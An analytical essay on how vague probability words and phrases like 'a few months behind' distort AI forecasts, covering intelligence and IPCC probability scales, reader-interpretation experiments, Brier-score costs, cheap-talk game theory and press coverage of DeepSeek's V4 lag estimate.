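The AI Futures Project's forecast is a useful test case because its event is fairly well defined and its deadline is clear. Suppose three readers see only the word "likely" and take it to mean 50, 72 and 95 percent, where 72 is the average reading among the American students and the others are the ends of their range. Suppose also that these probabilities apply only if there is no deliberate slowdown, and that all three readers see a 25 percent chance of a slowdown and a 10 percent chance of the event if one occurs. Their overall probabilities are then 40, 57 and 74 percent. The first reader would bet against the event, and the third would bet on it at odds of nearly 3 to 1.

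Readers' expectations may widen this gap. Someone who remembers Elon Musk's forecast for 2025 may read "likely" as barely more than a 50 percent chance. Lifland and his co-authors may also have had different numbers in mind, since a group can agree on "likely" when one member thinks 60 percent and another 85.

If nobody had slowed AI down and no such system had arrived by the end of 2027, the forecast's score would depend on what probability "likely" meant. Forecasters often score a prediction by the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. A forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25, the same as a coin toss, and one of 95 percent would score 0.90, which is a serious failure. Readers who knew only the word "likely" could not tell which score to give.

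## Whether standard probability scales make readers agree

Readers could score a forecast of "likely" if everyone agreed which percentages the word covers. Several institutions have tried to create this agreement with estimative language, a fixed list of probability words, each with a numerical range. In experiments, such a scale improves agreement much only when its numbers appear right beside the word, and some readers ignore them even then.

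### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to found the CIA office that produced intelligence estimates, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds.

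Kent then asked the members of the board that had approved the wording. The lowest odds they gave were 20 to 80 and the highest were 80 to 20. They had worked on the text together without noticing that they disagreed about the forecast.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to prevent this. They began with eleven phrases but settled on five because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. The final table included "almost certain" for 93 percent, give or take about 6, and "probable" for 75 percent, give or take about 12. Kent also wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, which ruled out phrases like "serious possibility". By that rule, OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra would count as "possible", since it gives no odds.

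Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that he was giving language "a bogus precision". *Towards Effective Management of Verbal Probability Expressions Using a Co-Learning Approach* (Fleiner and Vennekens, 2024) reports that the CIA never adopted his table.

### Four scales

US intelligence agencies now have an official scale with numbers, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published as *Analytic Standards* (2015). Britain's scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). NATO has a scale for its intelligence reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own.

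| US (ICD 203) | UK (all figures approximate) | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "almost no chance", 1–5% | "remote chance", above 0 to 5% | no separate term | "exceptionally unlikely", below 1%; "extremely unlikely", below 5% |
| "very unlikely", 5–20% | "highly unlikely", 10–20% | "highly unlikely", below 10% | "very unlikely", below 10% |
| "unlikely", 20–45% | "unlikely", 25–35% | "unlikely", 10–40% | "unlikely", below 33% |
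| "roughly even chance", 45–55% | "realistic possibility", 40% to just under 50% | "even chance", 40–60% | "about as likely as not", 33–66%; "more likely than not", above 50% |
| "likely", 55–80% | "likely", 55–75% | "likely", 60–90% | "likely", above 66% |
| "very likely", 80–95% | "highly likely", 80–90% | "highly likely", above 90% | "very likely", above 90% |
| "almost certain", 95–99% | "almost certain", 95% to just under 100% | no separate term | "extremely likely", above 95%; "virtually certain", above 99% |

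An analyst who thinks an event has an 85 percent chance should call it "very likely" on the US scale, "highly likely" on the UK scale and "likely" on NATO's. A 15 percent chance is "very unlikely" on the US scale and "unlikely" on NATO's. The US and UK, which share the most intelligence with NATO, therefore have to convert their terms whenever they write for it.

The British ranges have gaps between them, such as the one from 20 to 25 percent. Fleiner and Vennekens explain that the gaps are meant to make analysts commit to one range. The gaps cover about 30 of the 100 percentage points. An analyst who believes the chance is 52 percent has to change that estimate or pick a word whose range doesn't include it.

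The IPCC's probability ranges overlap. "Likely" means any chance above 66 percent, including those above 90 percent, which are also "very likely". A reader could easily assume that "likely" stops at 90 percent.

The scales match ordinary usage better for some words than for others. In the pooled studies of patients and the public, the average reading of "likely" was 72 percent, which fits all four scales. The average for "very likely" was 84 percent, which fits the US range but not the IPCC's. The average for "unlikely" was 18 percent, which fits the NATO and IPCC ranges but is below the US and British ones.

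### Likelihood and confidence

ICD 203 also requires analysts to state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, which is separate from how likely the event is. Suppose two analysts each see a 60 percent chance that a Chinese model will reach a certain ECI score by June. One has studied the test results of the last six models from each Chinese lab, and the other has heard a rumour. The first has good reason for more confidence. The second analyst's estimate is more likely to change when new evidence arrives, so a reader who can wait should do so before acting on it.

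US analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion". For example, "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that the chance is above 55 percent but the evidence is thin, or that the writer doubts the chance is that high. Fleiner and Vennekens cite findings that experts and laypeople mix up confidence and likelihood.

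The requirement to explain confidence grew out of the failure of the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which the National Intelligence University lists among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, Congress ordered reviews of whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty or confidence, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

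AI forecasters rarely separate how likely they think an event is from how much evidence they have for that estimate. A forecaster who writes "50 percent by 2032, but I'm very unsure" may mean that she has little evidence, or only that 50 percent is far from certainty.

### Four ways to show the numbers

Most institutions print their scale in a table and assume that readers will consult it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested whether this works on 924 members of the public, over half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports, including one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. The terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" appeared twice each. For every statement, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's writers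 meant.

Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four formats. The control group saw only the words. A second group could click a link to the ICD 203 table, and a third could hover over the phrase to see its range. The fourth group saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
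|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the hover feature did little to increase the overlap, partly because many people did not use them. Only 47 percent of those with the link ever clicked it, and they clicked it for two of the eight statements on average. Among people who used the link or the hover feature at least once, the overlap rose to 44 and 49 percent, respectively. These people may have been more careful readers to begin with.

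Of the four formats, the link is the most similar to a scale printed on a separate page. The experiment therefore suggests that if an AI company defines "likely" in an appendix, readers will understand the word only slightly better than if the company had not defined it.

The brackets also reduced the spread in people's best estimates, especially for "very unlikely" and "very likely". Less spread matters more for communication than agreement with the standard, because two readers who interpret a term the same way can understand each other even if they both disagree with ICD 203. Still, 18 percent of the best estimates fell outside the range printed in the sentence. Participants could get a perfect score by copying the numbers, so some must have overlooked the brackets or decided that the authors meant something else.

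### What the 66 percent measures

The 66 percent is the average overlap between the range a participant gave and the official range, not the share of readers who agreed with the standard. Wintle and colleagues divided the part the two ranges share by the whole span they cover together. For example, if someone thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to 20 percent, the ranges share 10 points and together cover 19, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53 percent. When the ranges do not touch, the score is negative.

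This measure can give odd results. Here is how four invented readers of "likely" (officially 55 to 80 percent) would score:

| Reader's range | Reader's best estimate | Overlap | Best estimate inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–80% | 70% | 100% | yes |
| 65–75% | 70% | 40% | yes |
| 40–95% | 70% | 45% | yes |
| 85–95% | 90% | −12.5% | no |

A reader who takes "likely" to mean 65 to 75 percent stays within the ICD 203 range, yet scores lower than one who thinks the word might mean 40 percent, which is outside it. Measuring the share of readers whose best estimate falls inside the range avoids this problem, but it counts answers of 55 and 80 percent as equally correct, although readers who gave them would bet quite differently.

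Neither measure shows whether people believed the forecast or acted on it. A participant could copy "55–80%" accurately while thinking the chance was 20%.

### The IPCC scale in several countries

The IPCC's scale did worse, even in its best format, than the words alone did in the test of ICD 203. In an earlier experiment described by Wintle and colleagues, the psychologist David Budescu and others showed people eight sentences from IPCC reports. People's interpretations were consistent with the scale 27 percent of the time when they had a link to the table and 40 percent when the sentences included the ranges. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a review by Dhami and Mandel, cites a rise from 28 to 54 percent when the ranges were in brackets.

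Budescu's data come from a large international study. Among participants with access to the IPCC's table, 27 percent of best estimates from Britain and 25 percent from Australia fell in the right range, according to *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, by Ho, Budescu and colleagues.

Overlapping thresholds are part of the reason readers don't interpret the terms as the scales intend. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris and others in which people read "unlikely" and "likely" as closer to 50 percent when the scale gave only a threshold, such as "above 66%", than when it gave both ends, as in "66–100%". Scale designers can easily fix this by giving both ends of each range.

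Disagreement that comes from readers' opinions is harder to fix. Budescu and his colleagues found that people's interpretations of the IPCC's probability terms varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues used statements about world affairs and found no link between readers' political orientation and their best estimates. Forecasts about AI may be more like the climate case, because many readers already have strong views about whether the technology is overrated or dangerous.

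Intelligence staff also depart from the official scales. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) asked 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets, without showing them a scale, how likely certain people were to belong to an insurgent group, given descriptions such as "remote chance". The median reading of "remote chance" was 30 percent, although the British range stops at about 5. The median for "highly unlikely" was 10 percent, which reverses the order of the two terms on the British scale.

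The Dutch participants were not native English speakers, but readers elsewhere also have trouble with "remote chance". Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian analysts which probability best matched each term, and their answers averaged 23 percent for "remote chance" and 19 percent for "very unlikely".

### Scales built from readers' own usage

If people cannot easily set aside what a word normally means to them, an institution could build its probability scale around those meanings. Ho and colleagues built such a scale.

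1. The 34 Canadian analysts rated how well each probability from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10, fitted each of eight phrases.
2. For each phrase, the researchers averaged the ratings into a single curve.
3. They placed the boundary between neighbouring phrases where the two curves cross, since beyond that point the other phrase fits better.

In a test with 27 British analysts, an average of 79 percent of their judgements fell within the new ranges, compared with 53 percent for the US scale and 56 percent for the UK scale then in use. In a similar exercise with IPCC terms, Ho and colleagues built scales from American readers' answers. About 40 to 50 percent of British and Australian best estimates fell within those scales' ranges.

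Part of this improvement comes from wider ranges. On one of the new climate scales, "very likely" means 75 to 100 percent, whereas the IPCC's range starts at 90. Readers' interpretations are more likely to fall within a wider range, but the term then gives them less information.

The same climate scale puts "likely" at 40 to 75 percent. An institution that adopted it could call an event "likely" while giving it only a 40 percent chance of happening. The range may reflect where the boundaries between curves fell, but it would mislead anyone who thinks "likely" means more probable than not.

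Ho and colleagues also say that no scale suits every subject. Applying their method to AI would mean asking readers of AI forecasts what "likely" means to them in that setting. Engineers and ministers might need different scales, or a compromise that fits neither group very well.

### What rounding to a word costs

A scale also discards information. On the US scale, an analyst must use "likely" for both a 56 percent chance and a 79 percent chance. Dhami and Mandel cite research on geopolitical forecasting in which researchers rounded forecasters' numerical estimates to broader categories and found that this reduced their accuracy.

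The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It averages the squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A 79 percent forecast scores 0.21², or 0.044, if the event happens and 0.79², or 0.624, if it doesn't. Some forecasters add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score.

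Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a 56 percent chance and another 100 a 79 percent chance, and she is perfectly calibrated, so 56 of the first group and 79 of the second happen. Her editor replaces all the numbers with "likely", and readers take the word to mean 67.5 percent, the middle of the US range.

| Events | Brier score with her numbers | Brier score with "likely" read as 67.5% |
|---|---|---|
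| 100 events at 56% | 0.246 | 0.260 |
| 100 events at 79% | 0.166 | 0.179 |
| All 200 | 0.206 | 0.219 |

The word makes the score about 6 percent worse. The general rule is simple. If the true chance is *p* and readers take the forecast to mean *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right is the score that the true probability would get, and the second is the penalty for the difference. Because the difference is squared, the penalty is very small for small errors and large for large ones.

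This makes it possible to compare the penalty for rounding with the penalty for misunderstanding. If chances are spread evenly across a range and readers assume the midpoint, the average penalty is the square of the range's width, divided by 12. For "likely" on the US scale, that is 0.25²/12, or about 0.005. For the climate readers' "likely", which is 35 points wide, it is about 0.010. But if a writer means 72 percent and a reader without a scale understands 95, which was the top answer among the American students, the penalty is 0.23², or 0.053, about ten times the average penalty for rounding on the US scale.

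A probability word is far better when everyone interprets it by the same scale, and a number is slightly better still. But many readers ignore the scale in practice, so they lose the precision of a number and also misunderstand the word.

For rare disasters, rounding a probability can greatly distort the expected cost while barely changing the Brier score. Suppose an accident that would cost $1 billion has a 0.1 percent chance of happening. The lowest US category starts at 1 percent, so the scale has no term for this, and a reader who is told "almost no chance" might assume 3 percent. The Brier penalty for this error is less than 0.001. But a reader deciding how much to spend on prevention would calculate an expected cost of $30 million, when the correct figure is $1 million. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers a 0.1 percent chance, but it also covers one in a million.

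### Objections to numbers

The UK government says its analysts use words instead of figures like 55 percent because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and figures could make them seem more precise than they are. A former US analyst goes further in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points and that analysts therefore seldom use the ICD 203 scale. The article proposes four broad categories instead of seven.

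Analysts may well be unable to tell 67 percent from 70, but writing 67 when the right figure is 70 adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score. The danger is that readers may trust the number too much and act on it. Dhami and Mandel describe an experiment that tested this with national security officials. Those who received precise numbers did not make riskier decisions than those who received words, were not overconfident, and were more willing to gather further information. This is a single study, but its participants were the kind of readers this concern is about.

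There is also evidence that fewer categories would waste some forecasters' skill. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which forecasters of events like those in intelligence reports could distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability. People asked to produce their own probability words usually come up with only five or six.

Analysts' dislike of numbers can fade with practice. Wintle and colleagues recount a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which analysts wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". At first they resisted the numbers, especially percentages, which they thought would look like the result of a scientific calculation. According to Barnes, who ran the trial, they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgements behind them.

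In the survey of 442 students, many preferred to write in words, but most wanted to receive numbers. Dhami and Mandel find little support in the research they review for the worry that readers who are bad at maths will not understand percentages. People with weaker number skills also have more trouble with probability words, and even the least numerate did no worse with precise numbers.

The best objection is to giving ranges in brackets, the format that did best in Wintle and colleagues' experiment. Dhami and Mandel report that some people take the top of a range as the correct value, while others base their decision on the bottom. In one study, nearly half the participants who saw a range postponed a decision to wait for more information, even though waiting cost them money. Wintle and colleagues' result doesn't answer this objection, because they measured only whether people understood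 the range.

Dhami and Mandel conclude that single numbers are usually best for important decisions, and ranges are better when the evidence cannot support a single number. If a writer pairs a probability word with a number, the order also matters. In an experiment they review, forecasters who turned out to be wrong lost more credibility if they had put the word first ("unlikely, 20%") than if they had put the number first.

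### Applying the scales to claims about AI

These scales could already be used for the probability part of an AI forecast. The AI Futures Project's "likely" for 2027 could have been "likely (55–80%)". With the same assumptions as before about a slowdown, readers who accepted that range would put the overall chance between 44 and 63 percent, instead of between 40 and 74. An author who thought the probability for 2027 was 85 percent could not have signed the sentence, so the group would have discovered the disagreement before publication, which Kent's board did not.

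A probability scale doesn't help with an undefined event such as "AGI", and none of the four scales covers "a few months behind" or "near-frontier". The experiments suggest that a writer should put the number next to the phrase, as in "a few months (3 to 5) behind", although the researchers tested only probabilities. The writer would still have to say which test the gap is measured on and whether it is counted backward or forward in time.

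Probability is easier to standardise than gaps between AI models because everyone measures it on the same scale from 0 to 1, whereas the gaps have no common unit. A definition such as "near-frontier (within 5 ECI points)" would be clear only to readers who know that index.

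## Why speakers stay vague, and what that does to shared beliefs

Headlines about AI rarely include numeric ranges, although "a few months (3 to 5) behind" is hardly longer than "a few months behind". Economists have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people do, to study why people choose inexact words. Their answers depend mainly on whether the speaker and the listener want the same thing.

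### When speaker and listener share a goal

Economist Barton Lipman first wrote *Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025) in 1999, and its entire abstract is "I don't know." The paper models communication as a game in which a speaker observes something, such as a man's height, and chooses a word. The listener hears the word and acts, and both get the same reward. Lipman treats a word as vague if the speaker uses it inconsistently, for example by calling the same man "tall" one day and "short" the next. He proves that this never beats the best consistent usage, because a speaker who switches between usages gets the average of their results, which cannot be higher than the best of them.

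In his main example, a speaker with only two words for height has to describe Mr X to a friend who will collect him at the airport. Their best plan is for the speaker to say "short" if Mr X is below the median height and "tall" if he is above it, and for the friend to approach the shortest or tallest person waiting accordingly. If three people are waiting and all heights are equally likely, the friend picks Mr X 58 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by guessing.

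The usual defences of vague words don't overcome the proof. A speaker who is unsure of someone's height can state exactly how unsure she is. A word that depends on context can have an exact cut-off for each context, such as 15 inches for a tall newborn and 6 feet 10 inches for a tall basketball player. Lipman thinks standard models leave something out, not that people should stop using vague words. He suspects that people often have only a vague view of the world to report. An analyst who calls a lab "close behind" may have no probabilities in mind that she could have stated instead.

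Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, object to Lipman's definition because a mathematician who sometimes writes *x* ≤ *y* and sometimes *y* ≥ *x* is inconsistent, but neither formula is vague. They call a word vague if the speaker leaves part of its meaning unspecified, as "around 40" means 40 plus or minus some unstated amount. Under that definition, a vague word can convey a speaker's beliefs better than a precise one. In their example, a speaker thinks that 40 people probably came to an event (64 percent), that 30 or 50 are possible (16 percent each), and that 10, 20, 60 and 70 are unlikely (1 percent each). The narrowest range she can safely give is "between 10 and 70". On a standard measure of how far the listener's beliefs are from hers, where 0 is a perfect match, that range scores 0.89 and "around 40" scores 0.65.

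Lipman replies that this works only if stating probabilities outright is costly for the speaker, as Égré and Spector assume.

### A lab that wants to look closer than it is

Labs and their readers often want different things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a speaker who knows a number and wants the listener to act on a somewhat different one, and showed that the speaker can credibly report only which of several ranges the number falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof, but the theorem was correct.

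Suppose a lab knows exactly how far it trails the frontier, and its readers think every lag from 0 to 12 months is equally likely. Readers want the best possible estimate. The lab wants them to believe a figure 1.2 months below the truth, and the further their estimate is from that target, the less it likes the result. (It doesn't want to look closer still, perhaps because customers would be disappointed.)

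Exact numbers cannot work here because readers cannot take them at face value. If they did, a lab that was 6 months behind would say it was 4.8 months behind. Readers who knew this would add 1.2 months to every figure, so the lab would say 3.6, and readers would have to add 2.4.

Two broad messages can survive, with "a few months" for lags below some cut-off *c* and "far behind" for lags above it. The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derive the general formula, and in months the steps are these:

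1. Readers who hear "a few months" estimate the middle of the range from 0 to *c*, which is *c*/2. Those who hear "far behind" estimate (*c* + 12)/2.
2. A lab whose lag is exactly *c* must find the two messages equally good. Otherwise labs just on one side of the cut-off would switch.
3. That lab wants readers to believe *c* − 1.2, so this target must lie halfway between the two estimates: *c* − 1.2 = *c*/2 + 3.
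4. Therefore *c* = 8.4.

"A few months" then covers everything from 0 to 8.4 months, and readers estimate 4.2 months. "Far behind" covers 8.4 to 12 months, and they estimate 10.2. A third message is impossible because the same reasoning makes each range 4.8 months shorter than the one below it, and three such ranges can add up to 12 months only if the last has a negative length.

The number of believable messages depends on how much the lab wants to shift the estimate.

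| How much closer the lab wants to look | Ranges it can credibly report (months) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 months | 0–4.4, 4.4–7.8, 7.8–10.2, 10.2–11.6, 11.6–12 |
| 0.5 months | 0–6, 6–10, 10–12 |
| 1.2 months | 0–8.4, 8.4–12 |
| 3 months or more | 0–12, so the message tells readers nothing |

The ranges are narrower for long lags because a lab that admits to being far behind is speaking against its own interest, so readers can believe it.

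The lab suffers from this too. Its readers' estimates typically miss its target by about 2.4 months (root mean square). The lab would do better on average if it could commit to publishing its exact lag, because the estimates would then always miss by 1.2 months. But once it knows its lag, it is tempted to exaggerate, and readers know that.

### What the example assumes

The cut-off of 8.4 months comes from a simple setting, and real claims about AI differ from it in several ways.

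- Readers know how much the lab wants to shift their estimate. Newspaper readers seldom do.
- Talk is free and nobody can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models silence looks bad. If a lab that wants to look as close as possible says nothing, readers might guess 6 months, so any lab with a shorter lag publishes. Silence then suggests 9 months, so labs below 9 publish too, and so on until only the worst stay quiet.
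- The lab speaks once. One that publishes figures every few months has a reputation to protect.
- The lab knows its lag exactly, although even outside evaluators with full test results disagree by months.
- Words mean only what speakers use them for. Dean points out that the names of football teams would do just as well.

The last assumption matters most for ordinary readers, who have their own idea of what "a few" means. Someone who takes it to mean 2 to 4 months would be right only 24 percent of the times this lab says it.

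DeepSeek's behaviour better fits the version with checkable claims. Anyone could test its V4 models, and the lag it stated was, if anything, longer than its own results implied.

The theory explains why a speaker with a stake in the answer would give little detail, but it also fails to explain why her words lack exact boundaries. Both of the lab's messages have an exact boundary at 8.4 months, so they are general and not vague.

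### Honest reasons for an inexact claim

The most common honest reason for vagueness is uncertainty, which makes "about 8 months" better than a falsely precise "8.0". Lipman mentions another reason, that speakers cannot foresee every situation in which people will use their words. Contracts require "appropriate care" because no list of duties would cover everything. "Significant lead" in Anthropic's safety policy may be vague for the same reason, since nobody writing it could know what a lead would look like in two years.

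A speaker may also know more than she can reveal. An official whose estimate rests on secret intelligence about a Chinese lab might say "months" because "five months" would hint at the source. OpenAI may have left the scores out of its August announcement about Astra because detailed results might have helped attackers or competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell secrecy from evasion, because the precise figure is missing in both cases.

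Limited space only partly explains vague headlines, because "trails by 3–6 months" is about as short as "trails by months, not years".

Some inexactness can even help when the two sides have different aims. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, added random errors to Crawford and Sobel's game, so that a message occasionally arrives garbled. Their worked example is the mirror image of the lab with a 1.2-month stake. If 1 message in 126 is garbled, three messages can survive instead of two:

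| Lab's true lag | Readers' estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8.16 months | 4.08 months |
| 8.16 to 11.52 months | 9.84 months |
| 11.52 to 12 months | 10.8 months |

Readers who get the worst message allow for the chance that it is an error, so they estimate 10.8 months instead of nearly 12. This makes the worst news less damaging to admit, and the labs that are furthest behind become willing to send it. Both sides gain slightly on average, with the average squared error of readers' estimates falling by about 3 percent. The benefit is larger when the lab's and readers' interests differ more. If the lab wanted to look between 3 and 6 months closer than it is, some messages would be believable, but only because errors are possible.

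Blume and colleagues mention vague words as one source of misunderstanding, but the errors they study are random and unrelated to the message. A reader who always takes "a few" to mean 2 to 4 makes the same error every time, so their result does not apply directly to claims about AI.

### Words with two meanings

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, blame a different feature of AI language, polysemy, in which one word has several related meanings. It is strategic, in their account, when a speaker benefits from the overlap. For example, "agent" suggests to most people something that acts on its own intentions, but to an engineer it can mean a program that calls a language model in a loop. A company can benefit from the first meaning and fall back on the second when someone objects. They call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight".

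Their argument has four steps:

1. Many AI terms, including "hallucination", "reasoning" and "alignment", have a rich everyday meaning and a narrow technical one.
2. People outside the field predictably hear the everyday meaning.
3. Funders, journalists and investors reward the more exciting words, so the words spread.
4. The words therefore feed hype and distort public understanding and policy.

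Vague language can mislead readers without anyone intending it. On one view, people who keep using a term are responsible for misunderstandings they can foresee, even if a footnote disowns the everyday meaning. A good example is the well-known paper on "chain of thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. The paper left open whether the model was really reasoning, but according to its title, the method "elicits reasoning".

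They support the first two steps with many examples, although they did not test how readers understand the terms. The last step is a causal claim, but they did not measure any effect on funding, policy or belief. They cite research in which people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, but that research concerns knowledge, not wording. The argument is hard to refute because they count both excessive enthusiasm and excessive fear as results of the same words. An experiment could test the argument by giving one group a text with the usual terms and another group the same text with literal descriptions. LaCroix and colleagues have already written a table of such descriptions.

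Some of those descriptions show how hard the task is. The table replaces "hallucination" with "output divergence from training distribution", but elsewhere the paper describes an invented citation as a statistically likely output given that distribution. "Made-up answer" would be clearer and more accurate. The argument also assumes that the everyday meaning exaggerates what the system does, which was easier to maintain about "reasoning" before AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem.

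Claims about gaps aren't among their examples, but "closes the gap" fits their account well. It can mean that the gap became smaller or that it disappeared, so a company can let readers think the gap disappeared while defending only the claim that it became smaller. "Frontier" works similarly, since a company could advertise a "frontier model" and, if challenged, point to California's computing threshold. "A few months" doesn't fit, because it has no technical definition to fall back on. A speaker who uses it escapes criticism only because nobody can say where "a few" ends.

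### Who gains from a small gap and who from a large one

A trailing lab usually wants the gap to look small, because customers and investors like a lab that is nearly level with the leader. DeepSeek had such a reason in April. Insiders said the company opened itself to outside investment in the middle of that month, according to *DeepSeek V4*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology.

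Critics of export controls can cite a small gap too. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of a 3 percent gap, says that China's progress has led people to question whether the controls work. It also says that the best Chinese model ranked sixth on the test and that only 3 of the top 15 were Chinese, which someone could cite to make the gap look large.

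Leading labs want customers to see a large gap. So do defenders of the current controls, such as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. But a US lab that wants tighter controls can make a stronger case with a small gap, as Anthropic did in July when it warned that Chinese rivals were catching up fast. The size of a stated gap is a poor guide to what the speaker wants. A trailing lab may prefer to look further behind. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* suggests that DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag was unusually honest or an attempt to set low expectations before independent tests.

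Speakers with opposite stakes can describe the same lag in opposite ways. Suppose the true lag is 6 months. A lab that wants the lag to look 1.2 months shorter says "a few months" for any lag under 8.4 months, and readers who know its stake estimate 4.2 months. A lobbyist who wants the lag to look 1.2 months longer says "far behind" for any lag over 3.6 months, and readers who know her stake estimate 7.8 months. Both speakers use the words as their readers expect.

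A reader who hears both the lab and the lobbyist can make a better estimate than from either alone. The lab's words rule out anything above 8.4 months and the lobbyist's rule out anything below 3.6, which leaves an estimate of 6 months. This assumes that neither speaker takes the other into account, and that the reader knows what each wants.

### Two readers who think they agree

Suppose two readers both think a Chinese lab's lag is equally likely to be any whole number of months from 1 to 12. Both then read that the lab is "a few months" behind. The first takes "a few" to mean 2 to 4, and the second takes it to mean 3 to 8. Each rules out the values outside their range and considers those within it equally likely.

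| | Before, both readers | After, first reader | After, second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lags still possible | 1 to 12 months | 2 to 4 months | 3 to 8 months |
| Average lag | 6.5 months | 3 months | 5.5 months |
| Chance of 6 months or more | 58% | 0% | 50% |

The two readers agreed completely before they read the sentence and now disagree by 2.5 months. Both would still describe the lag as "a few months", so they think they agree. Psychologists have described the same illusion of communication with probability words. A pollster who asked both readers whether the lab was a few months behind would find that they agreed.

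Real readers would not rule values out so sharply. If each reader allows a 10 percent chance that the writer used the phrase carelessly, so it gives no information about the lag, the chances of a lag of 6 months or more become about 6 percent and 51 percent, which is still a large difference.

Their disagreement shows when they have to make a decision. If a committee should act whenever the chance of a lag of at least 6 months is above 25 percent, the second reader votes to act and the first votes against. Because they seem to agree on the facts, each may conclude that the other is too cautious or too reckless.

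New evidence does not necessarily bring the two readers' beliefs closer together. If a test result is three times as likely when the lag is 6 months or more as when it is shorter, the second reader's probability of a lag that long rises from 50 to 75 percent. With the sharp reading, the first reader's stays at 0, because evidence cannot raise a probability from zero. She would have to realise that she had misread "a few", which she could not learn from the test result.

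If both then write about the lab, the first may write "about three months" and the second "nearly half a year". Someone who reads both articles would think that two sources had measured the lag and got different answers.

### How the press retold "3 to 6 months"

DeepSeek's estimate of "approximately 3 to 6 months" became vaguer in a similar way within a day or so of V4's release. DeepSeek itself, in its description of the model for people downloading it, wrote that V4 Pro "significantly bridges the gap" with leading closed models on reasoning and agent tasks.

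TechCrunch's headline was *DeepSeek previews new AI model that ‘closes the gap’ with frontier models* (2026). Elad (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Preview Closes Gap With Top AI Models*, used the same verb without quotation marks, which made a company's claim read like a fact. daily.dev's summary of the TechCrunch story, published under the same headline, softened the claim to "nearly close the gap" on reasoning tests and applied the 3 to 6 months to knowledge tests, a different skill from the one the figure originally described.

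In *DeepSeek says its new V4 models trail OpenAI and Google by months*, Roy added "not years" in the headline and opened the article by saying the models were "just months away from catching up". This turned a statement that V4 resembled the best models of some months earlier into a forecast. Further down, Roy did give the original figure of 3 to 6 months, so a careful reader could find it.

ChinaTalk used the same figure to argue the opposite. It wrote that V4 "did not close the gap", quoted the estimate of 3 to 6 months as an admission, and added that the lag felt longer. The Next Web quoted the estimate in full, including the word "approximately", so journalists who shortened it did so by choice or habit.

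We can easily work out how the different wordings affect a reader who again starts by treating each number of months from 1 to 12 as equally likely.

| What she reads | Average lag she then expects | Chance of 6 months or more |
|---|---|---|
| "3 to 6 months" | 4.5 months | 25% |
| "Months, not years" | 6.5 months | 58% |
| "Closes the gap", taken to mean there is none | 0 months | 0% |

She learns nothing from "months, not years" because she had never considered a lag of several years. The official who expected a two-year gap would learn a lot from it. "Closes the gap" contradicts the source if she takes it literally, but not if she takes it to mean that the gap shrank.

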